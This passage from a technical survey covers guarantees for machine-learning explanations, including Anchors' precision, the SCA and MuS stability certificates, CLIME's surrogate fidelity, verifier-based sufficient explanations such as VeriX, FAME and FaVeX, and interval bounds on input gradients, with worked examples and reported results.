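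A rule with high precision can also have exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used formal reasoning to search for exceptions to Anchors' rules for boosted trees. On four of five datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of the rules had at least one exception, while on the fifth only 3.0% did. The 95% threshold permits exceptions, so these results don't contradict it. Some of the exceptions may also be combinations of features that never occur in the data.

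### Finding a short rule

A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. The probabilistic version requires only that the probability of the prediction staying the same is at least a given threshold. Anchors calls this probability precision, and *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) calls it local sufficiency.

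A rule that fixes every feature always has a precision of 1 but explains nothing, so the aim is a short rule. Anchors gives no guarantee about length, as *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* points out. Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise how hard it is to find the shortest rule:

| Model | Shortest rule without exceptions | Shortest rule above a precision threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time | No polynomial-time algorithm unless counting problems are easy (FP = #P) |
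| Decision tree | NP-hard | No polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

The two classes in the last row are believed to be harder than NP, because even checking a proposed rule is difficult. For Σ₂ᵖ, the check involves ruling out every exception, and for NP^PP, it involves counting the exceptions exactly.

Allowing exceptions makes the search harder partly because adding a true condition can lower a rule's precision. For the model that answers 1 when 5x_1 + x_2 − 3x_3 + 2x_4 − x_5 ≥ 5, the rule "x_1 = 1 and x_3 = 0" has a precision of 7/8 when fair coin tosses set the free features. Adding "x_5 = 1" lowers it to 3/4. A search that deletes conditions one at a time can therefore stop at a rule that still contains a shorter valid one.

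For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues get around the hardness by allowing a small change in the precision threshold. Their algorithm picks a threshold at random within ε of the requested one, ranks the features by how much they support the prediction, and adds them in that order until the precision estimated from samples is high enough. It returns a shortest rule for the chosen threshold with probability 1 − γ, in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²γ²) for d features. This works when each free feature is set by a fair coin toss.

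Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that the problem becomes easier if one set of features must serve for all inputs. The requirement then applies to the average precision over inputs, which never falls when a feature is added. Deleting features one at a time therefore leads to a set from which no more can be removed without breaking the requirement. When the distribution is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to evaluate. For a single prediction by a neural network or tree ensemble, the corresponding problem remains NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a rule whose length is within a bounded factor of the shortest.

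These results concern the search for a short rule. Estimating the precision of a given rule by sampling is easy, whatever the model.

Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that when inputs vary in size, sometimes no part of an input is sufficient. For example, the text "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole text "great" is not a sufficient explanation of its own label. Nine of the ten text, protein and molecule datasets they examined contain such pairs, so no classifier that fits the labels in those datasets has sufficient explanations for all inputs. The problem can't arise for fixed-size images or tables, because no complete input contains another.

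A rule can have high sampled precision and still fail on inputs that the sampling distribution never produces. The distribution in the Anchors paper keeps a sentence's length and replaces words only with others of the same part of speech. Starting from "This film is great", it never inserts "not", so the rule that "great" is present could reach a precision near 1 even if it fails on "This film is not great".

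### Does the prediction survive more features?

Methods such as LIME and SHAP score every feature, and users often keep only the highest-scoring ones as the explanation. For an image, they show the model a few patches and black out the rest. If the explanation is good, the model's prediction should stay the same when some of the hidden patches are revealed. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model classifies the patches selected by LIME as "loggerhead sea turtle", but changes its answer to "coral reef" when three more are revealed.

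Jin and colleagues define a perturbation set for each explanation, containing every selection that keeps all the explanation's features and adds at most r others. The stability rate is the share of these selections for which the model predicts the same class as for the explanation alone. An explanation is hard-stable at radius r if the rate is 100%. Soft stability is the rate itself. Since the comparison is with the masked image, an explanation can be stable even if the model predicts a different class for the full image.

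This set is finite, unlike an l-infinity ball, so a customer can prove hard stability at small radii by querying every member. Jin and colleagues divide an image into 196 patches and select a quarter, leaving 147 hidden. The perturbation set then has 148 members for r = 1, 10,879 for r = 2, 529,544 for r = 3 and about 553 million for r = 5.

For larger radii, the Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) draws N selections uniformly from the set and counts how often the class stays the same. It comes with two theorems:

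- **Soft stability.** If N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), the observed share is within ε of the true stability rate with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Hard stability.** If N ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) and every sample keeps the class, then, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of the set changes it.

The first theorem is Hoeffding's inequality, and the second is the basic guarantee for samples without violations. They require the following numbers of samples:

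| ε | δ | Soft stability | Hard stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |

The second certificate's name is misleading, because the certificate bounds the fraction of violations but doesn't exclude them. Suppose one patch changes the class whenever it appears. At r = 3, about 2% of the selections include that patch, so there is a 64% chance that 22 samples all miss it. Because the set of selections is finite, a bound smaller than one selection's share would exclude violations altogether. But at r = 3 and 90% confidence, this would take about 1.2 million samples, more than twice the number of queries needed to check every selection once.

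Uniform sampling also mostly selects the largest additions. At r = 3, about 98% of the selections add exactly three patches, so the result provides little information about the effect of adding just one. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative: computing a separate rate for each number of added features and taking the lowest.

### A worst-case guarantee for a smoothed model

Two years earlier, *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) had certified hard stability, which allows no exceptions, but for a smoothed version of the original model. Its method, MuS, hides features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. The smoothed model makes many copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ, then runs the original model on them and averages the class probabilities.

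Adding one feature to an explanation can affect only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. Adding r features therefore changes each averaged class probability by at most rλ. The top class can lose that much and the runner-up can gain it, so the prediction stays the same for every r below

(p_A − p_B)/(2λ),

where p_A and p_B are the averaged probabilities of the top two classes for the explanation alone. With λ = 0.25, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the formula gives 1.4, so any one feature can be added safely. The radius can never exceed 1/(2λ), which is 2 in this case, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1.

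The certificate needs no confidence level either, because the averages are computed exactly. The argument holds even if the masks don't hide features independently, so Xue and colleagues use a set of only 64 masks in which each feature appears with the right frequency, and run the model on all of them.

Gaussian noise would be unsuitable here because it can change a hidden feature's mask value from zero to a small number. Part of the feature that should be hidden would then be included in the model's input.

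### Comparing SCA and MuS

Jin and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. The image models were a Vision Transformer and two residual networks, and the language model was RoBERTa, with each token counting as one feature. Each explanation was the top quarter of features according to LIME, SHAP, two gradient-based methods or a random ranking. SCA used ε = δ = 0.1, which requires 150 samples.

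SCA gave informative results for additions of up to about 100 patches. MuS certified nothing beyond its limit of 1/(2λ), which is one feature for λ = 0.5, two for λ = 0.25 and four for λ = 0.125. MuS was sometimes competitive with SCA, but only on RoBERTa, at small radii and with heavy smoothing. SCA also distinguished between explanation methods on images. LIME and SHAP were more stable than the gradient-based methods, and all of them were more stable than the random ranking.

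Jin and colleagues conclude that SCA gives stronger guarantees, but their plots compare different quantities. For MuS, a value of 60% means that 60% of the inputs have a proof covering every addition of up to r features. For SCA's soft certificate, it means that the predicted class stays the same under about 60% of the additions. SCA certifies larger radii because its guarantee is weaker. At r = 1, neither method is necessary, since querying all 148 selections takes fewer queries than SCA's 150 samples and gives a proof for the original model.

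SCA has the advantage of certifying the original model. A MuS certificate, like one from Gaussian smoothing, is useful only to people who use the smoothed model and accept its lower accuracy. Xue and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as small, though more pronounced for a residual network. Jin and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, consider it severe at the levels of smoothing that give useful radii. They find that milder smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raises the sampled stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

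### How often does a surrogate agree with the model?

A third type of guarantee concerns the surrogate. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a variant of LIME in which the user specifies the relevant inputs with a logical formula, such as one that selects male applicants without a college degree. CLIME defines fidelity as the share of these inputs for which the surrogate and the model predict the same class.

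The certificate's estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true fidelity with probability at least 1 − δ. Estimating a very low fidelity this precisely would take too many samples, so CLIME first checks whether the fidelity reaches a minimum γ. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, this check takes 294 samples. A separate program samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy the formula, and the calculation accounts for the small deviation from uniformity.

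On income data, the average fidelity was 0.68 for men without a degree. It rose to 0.98 when the formula also required that their capital gains and losses be unknown. Like a trust region, the result shows where a simple explanation is adequate, but CLIME's fidelity counts how often the model and the surrogate predict the same class. If the model gives an input a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.99, CLIME counts this as agreement, while Ecertify would record a fidelity of only 0.52.

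| Method | Inputs considered | What it certifies | For which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Random inputs that satisfy the rule | The prediction stays the same with at least a set probability | Original |
| SCA | Selections with up to r added features | The prediction stays the same for a share of them | Original |
| MuS | Selections with up to r added features | The prediction stays the same for all of them | Smoothed |
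| CLIME | Inputs that satisfy a logical formula | The surrogate predicts the same class for a share of them | Original |

None of these guarantees implies robustness on an l-infinity ball. A ball allows every feature to change slightly, whereas an anchor fixes some features and allows the others to change completely, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

The three sampling methods also depend on the model behaving the same way on samples as on real inputs, and a dishonest supplier can exploit this. Shrotri and colleagues tested an attack in which a classifier decides by race when an input looks real and by a harmless feature when it looks artificial. Nearly all of LIME's samples look artificial, and the harmless feature ranked first in all 200 explanations on a dataset about reoffending. Even a precise fidelity estimate on such samples wouldn't reveal the use of race. When CLIME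 sampled only inputs that differed from nearby real cases in at most two features, race ranked first in 60% of the explanations.

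## Can an explanation be certified with white-box access?

The methods in the last two sections assume that the user can only query the model, so they estimate how good an explanation is from those queries. Someone who has the weights can use a verifier instead of sampling to prove that a statement about an explanation holds for every input in a ball.

### Fidelity as a verification problem

Let D(x) = e(x) − g(x) be the explanation's error at x. Fidelity is 1 − |D(x)|, so a ball is a trust region for the threshold θ exactly when D stays between −(1 − θ) and 1 − θ on the whole ball. If g is a network and e is linear, then D is also a network, with the same hidden layers as g plus a direct connection from the inputs to the output. A verifier can therefore bound D as it bounds a margin, once from above and once from below.

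Alpha-beta-CROWN already handles such combinations. One example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues subtracts a function's value after a time step from its value before the step. Both the function and the controller may be networks. The application to trust regions below only gives an existing kind of verifier a different function to bound, but it does not come from a paper.

For the small network's margin, the explanation 2.5 − x1 and a threshold of 0.75, the error is

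D = h1 + h2 − x1,

and the exact trust region around (0, 0), calculated earlier, has a half-width of 0.25. A verifier has to derive bounds on D from the weights.

On a ball of half-width w, both sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 lie between −2w and 2w. Linear relaxation replaces each hidden unit with its upper line, z/2 + w, which gives

D ≤ (z1/2 + w) + (z2/2 + w) − x1 = 2w,

because z1 + z2 = 2x1. Lower lines with a slope of 1/2 give D ≥ 0. The fidelity is therefore at least 1 − 2w, and a single pass of linear relaxation proves a trust region of half-width 0.125. Interval arithmetic allows an error of up to 5w and proves only 0.05.

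Splitting on the signs of both sums makes the error linear in each case:

| z1 | z2 | Error D | Largest error in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 | w |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x2 | w |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | −x2 | w |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | −x1 | w |

The error is at most w in every case, which proves the full half-width of 0.25. Splitting on only one of the two neurons doesn't help, because the bound remains 2w.

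Linear relaxation certified two thirds of the largest possible half-width for the prediction, but only half for the explanation. It overestimates by w in both problems. This matters more for the explanation, because its error may not exceed 0.25, while the prediction's margin is 2.5 at the centre. Subtracting a good linear explanation removes much of what the relaxation bounds exactly and leaves the nonlinear remainder, which it bounds loosely.

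To find the largest trust region, a user can run a binary search over half-widths, calling the verifier at each step. The verifier either proves that the half-width is valid or finds a counterexample, which shows that it is too large. For example, the input (0.26, 0) has a fidelity of 0.74, which rules out a half-width of 0.26. If the verifier decides every case, ten runs narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000.

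This method easily handles the sum example, on which Ecertify's sampling fails. The error in that example is linear near the explained input, so the exact half-width, 1/d, follows directly from the error's coefficients.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow small decision trees as explanations. A verifier could handle these by cutting the ball along the tree's thresholds, since the explanation is constant in each resulting box. They mention earlier white-box work that certifies ordinary explanations by model counting, which counts the inputs that satisfy a logical formula. They say it covers only tree-based models and quantized networks, uses a different criterion from fidelity, and is hard to scale.

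### Features that provably suffice

Most published work that uses verifiers is about finding sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that guarantee a prediction when fixed. Within a ball of radius w, the other features may move by at most w instead of taking any value. If the prediction is robust on the ball, the empty set is sufficient and explains nothing. These explanations are therefore informative only on balls that contain adversarial examples.

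Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, find a sufficient set with one verifier call per feature:

1. Rank the features by how much the predicted class's score drops when one sets the feature to zero or inverts it. Start with the least sensitive.
2. Let the next feature vary by up to w, together with all the features already freed, and hold the rest at their original values. Ask the verifier whether the prediction can change.
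3. If the verifier proves that it can't, free the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the feature in the explanation.
4. Continue until every feature is either free or kept.

If the verifier is sound, the kept features are sufficient. If it is also complete, the set is minimal, meaning that removing any one feature would break the guarantee. Each kept feature then comes with a counterexample in which changing it, along with the free features, changes the prediction. A verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" still gives a sufficient set, but the set may be larger than necessary.

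On the small network with a half-width of 1.3, the search first frees x2. With x1 fixed at 0, the margin is 2.5 − |x2|, which is at least 1.2. Freeing x1 as well allows the input (1.3, 0), where the margin is −0.1, so the explanation is x1 alone.

A minimal set isn't always the smallest possible one, and the order of the features can decide which set the search finds. Take the margin

m = 2.5 − 2x1 − x2 − x3

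on the ball with its centre at the origin and half-width 1. If the search frees x1 first, the margin can fall to 0.5, which leaves no room for x2 or x3, so the explanation contains both. If it starts with x2 and x3, it can free both and keeps only x1. Ranking by sensitivity picks the second order here, but in general it is a heuristic.

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of only ten ReLUs each. At a half-width of 0.05, the average explanation contained 181 of the 784 pixels and took 175 seconds to compute. The average rose to 294 pixels when a random order replaced the sensitivity order, and to 331 when they kept the sensitivity order but used the incomplete verifier DeepPoly. For a small convolutional network that recognises ten kinds of traffic sign, explanations at a half-width of 0.005 contained 357 of 1,024 pixels and took 14 minutes.

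The explanations often include parts of the background. For a handwritten "2", some dark pixels have to stay dark because brightening them could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". A person asked to mark the important pixels would probably leave these out.

Anchors' explanations for the same MNIST network were larger, averaging 495 pixels. But VeriX allows pixels outside the explanation to change by only 0.05, while Anchors replaces them with parts of other images. A VeriX explanation can therefore be smaller and still fail if someone replaces the background.

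The method also works for regression, where it requires the output to change by at most δ. Wu and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway. This limit on the output is the same condition as for a trust region with a constant explanation and θ = 1 − δ, except that only the free features may vary.

### Making the checks faster

The time for an explanation depends on the number of verifier calls and the time per call. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) shorten the calls by running them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly on the region and use intervals to account for the effect on the next layer. The smaller network outputs ranges that contain the original network's scores, so a set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

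If a check on the smaller network fails, the algorithm runs the resulting counterexample through the original network. If the prediction also changes in the original, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the algorithm restores some neurons and repeats the check. The search starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each step.

In the small network with x1 fixed at 0 and a half-width of 1.3, a simple version of this replaces h2 with its range, [0, 1.3]. The lower bound on the margin is then 2.5 − h1 − 1.3, which falls to −0.1 at x2 = 1.3. But the original margin at that input is 1.2, because h2 is zero there. After the verifier restores h2, the check succeeds.

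| Data | Network | Half-width | Time on the full network | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional and 2 dense hidden layers | 0.001 | 31 min | 20 min |
| Traffic signs | 2 convolutional and 1 dense hidden layer | 0.01 | 6.5 h | 2.8 h |

Both searches converge to the same explanation, but under a time limit the one with merging finds a smaller one. After 10,000 seconds on traffic signs, it had reduced the explanation to 231 pixels on average, compared with 502 for the search on the full network. But the balls are very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a half-width of 0.001 is about a quarter of a brightness step, so the CIFAR-10 ball contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

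Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from Anchors. Only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on traffic signs and 3% on CIFAR-10. The others may still meet Anchors' own guarantee, which permits exceptions.

Other work reduces the number of calls. VeriX+, introduced in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) as the successor to VeriX, tries to free a batch of features with one call and divides the batch if the call fails. Features that pass separate tests can't always be freed together. In the three-feature example above, each feature passes on its own, but freeing all three lets the margin fall to −1.5.

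*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) chooses a batch of features to free directly from a linear lower bound on the margin. It calculates the most that freeing each feature can lower the bound, and keeps the batch's total within a limit. In the example, the amounts are 2, 1 and 1 and the limit is 2.5, so the method frees the two features with the smallest amounts and keeps x1. With more than two classes, each rival class has its own limit, which makes the best batch NP-hard to find. A greedy rule came within nine features of the optimum on average and was about ten times faster.

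After each batch, FAME recomputes the linear bounds on a region where only a limited number of further features may vary at once. This smaller region gives tighter bounds, which may let FAME free more features. FAME's explanations were smaller than VeriX+'s on three of four networks and took less time on all four. For a convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME kept 322 pixels after 7 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 338 after 185 seconds. FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its loose bounds. On a convolutional MNIST network, a final run of VeriX+ reduced the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114, but increased the total search time from 6 seconds to 34.

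Consecutive checks differ by only one or a few features, so FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuses the case splits from the previous check. It also starts its search for a counterexample from the lowest-margin input found so far and varies only the new features. Compared with binary search using the same verifier, this cut the average time on traffic-sign networks from 345 to 26 seconds with 20 ReLUs and from 477 to 30 seconds with 100 ReLUs.

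### Provable but large explanations

On larger networks, the verifier often times out before finding a proof or a counterexample. The usual search then keeps the feature being tested, although it may be irrelevant. On a seven-layer MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the search took four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no counterexample for any of those 452, so the set may be far from minimal.

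FaVeX therefore divides the features into three groups: invariant, unknown, and those with a counterexample. If a check times out, the feature counts as unknown, and later checks let it vary along with the invariant features. This enlarges the region in which the verifier can look for counterexamples to the remaining features. On the same MNIST network, the search took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, while another 249 were unknown. A user still has to fix both groups for the guarantee to hold, but the pixels with counterexamples are known to matter.

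The table shows FaVeX's results on MNIST. The last two rows use the division into three groups.

| Network | Half-width | Pixels kept, of 784 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 10 ReLUs | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| 2 layers of 50 ReLUs | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| 3 layers, convolutional | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| 7 layers, convolutional | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The half-widths differ, so network size alone doesn't explain the growth. The last row is also an average over just three images. On CIFAR-10, with a half-width of 16/255, the seven-layer network's explanations contained 733 of 1,024 pixels (72%) and took almost two hours. An explanation that large gives the user little idea of why the network assigned the class it did.

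Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, because an informative explanation requires a ball on which the prediction can change. The two convolutional networks were specially trained to be robust and easy to verify, and the MNIST versions were trained for a half-width of 0.2. The verifier therefore has to be run at half-widths where robustness starts to fail. Many of the checks are then close to the boundary between true and false, where relaxations are least likely to settle them.

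Another option is to build a model that is easier to explain. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, each taking a single feature as input, so the worst effects of different features also add up, as in the three-feature example. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this structure to reduce the number of verifier calls from exponential to logarithmic, or from linear to logarithmic for easier versions of the task. Each call also involves only a small, one-input network.

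These models can't represent interactions between features, which limits their accuracy. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models that allow interactions. Under suitable conditions on the interactions, the worst-case number of calls falls from exponential to linear. Finding the smallest sufficient set remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard even if each interaction involves only a bounded number of features. According to both papers, verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art networks.

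Searching for a linear explanation's trust region takes one verifier call for each half-width tried, so it might take ten calls, compared with hundreds for a sufficient set. But each of those ten calls lets every feature vary, while many checks for a sufficient set hold most features fixed, so the total time could be higher or lower than for a sufficient set.

### Bounding the gradient

Many explanation methods rely on the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature. An attacker can sometimes alter an image imperceptibly so that its gradient highlights arbitrary pixels. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) proves limits on how much such an attack can change the gradient. Its method propagates intervals forwards through the network and then backwards through the gradient computation. This gives a guaranteed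 range for each partial derivative over the whole ball and takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs of the network.

They use the gradient of the training loss, but the margin's gradient shows the idea more simply. In the small network, let s1 and s2 be 1 when the corresponding hidden unit is on and 0 when it is off. The margin's gradient is then

(−s1 − s2, s2 − s1).

On any ball around (0, 0), each unit can be on or off, so the first component ranges over [−2, 0] and the second over [−1, 1]. On the ball with centre (2, 0) and half-width 0.5, both units are always on, so the gradient is (−2, 0) throughout. This certifies that no attack within this ball can change the explanation.

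To rule out an attack that aims for a particular explanation, Wicker and colleagues move each component of the target to the nearest value in its guaranteed interval. If the result is too far from the target, no input in the ball can produce the target. If it is close enough, the check is inconclusive, because the intervals may allow combinations of values that no input in the ball produces. Around (0, 0), for example, they allow the gradient (0, 1), but the network's only gradients are (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−2, 0).

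Bounds on the gradient also give a trust region. Suppose a linear explanation has weights α_1, …, α_d and matches the model at x0. Adding up the changes along the straight line from x0 to any x in the ball gives

|g(x) − e(x)| ≤ w · (the sum over i of the largest |∂g/∂x_i − α_i| in the ball).

For the explanation 2.5 − x1, the weights are −1 and 0, and both differences are at most 1. The error is therefore at most 2w, which proves a half-width of 0.125, the same as linear relaxation. This bound uses the differences between the slopes of the model and the explanation, whereas the Lipschitz bound that Dhurandhar and colleagues propose as a starting point adds the slopes.

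Interval bounds on explanations are loose for ordinary networks, as they are for predictions. Wicker and colleagues obtained useful certificates only after they added the widths of the gradient's intervals to the training loss. On chest X-rays, an ordinary network withstood the attacks they tried, but their method could not certify its explanations. Either a stronger attack would succeed, or the intervals are too wide to prove that none would.

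The new loss pushes the network to be almost linear on each training ball, which can reduce accuracy. On MNIST, test accuracy fell by about 2% for every 0.01 of half-width used in training. It fell by 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on photographs of skin conditions, but didn't fall on two financial datasets. With this training, a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 128 neurons was certified over the entire input space. No image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can make its gradient match any of the tested targets, each of which highlights a small patch near a corner.

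The same calculation covers small changes to the weights, which a supplier might make to hide that a model relies on gender or race. The certificates for medical images hold when each weight changes by up to 2.5%, so a supplier who makes larger changes can still corrupt the explanations.

These certificates apply to the retrained network. Someone who has to explain a model already in use can still compute the gradient's ranges from its weights, but those ranges will probably be too wide to certify anything.
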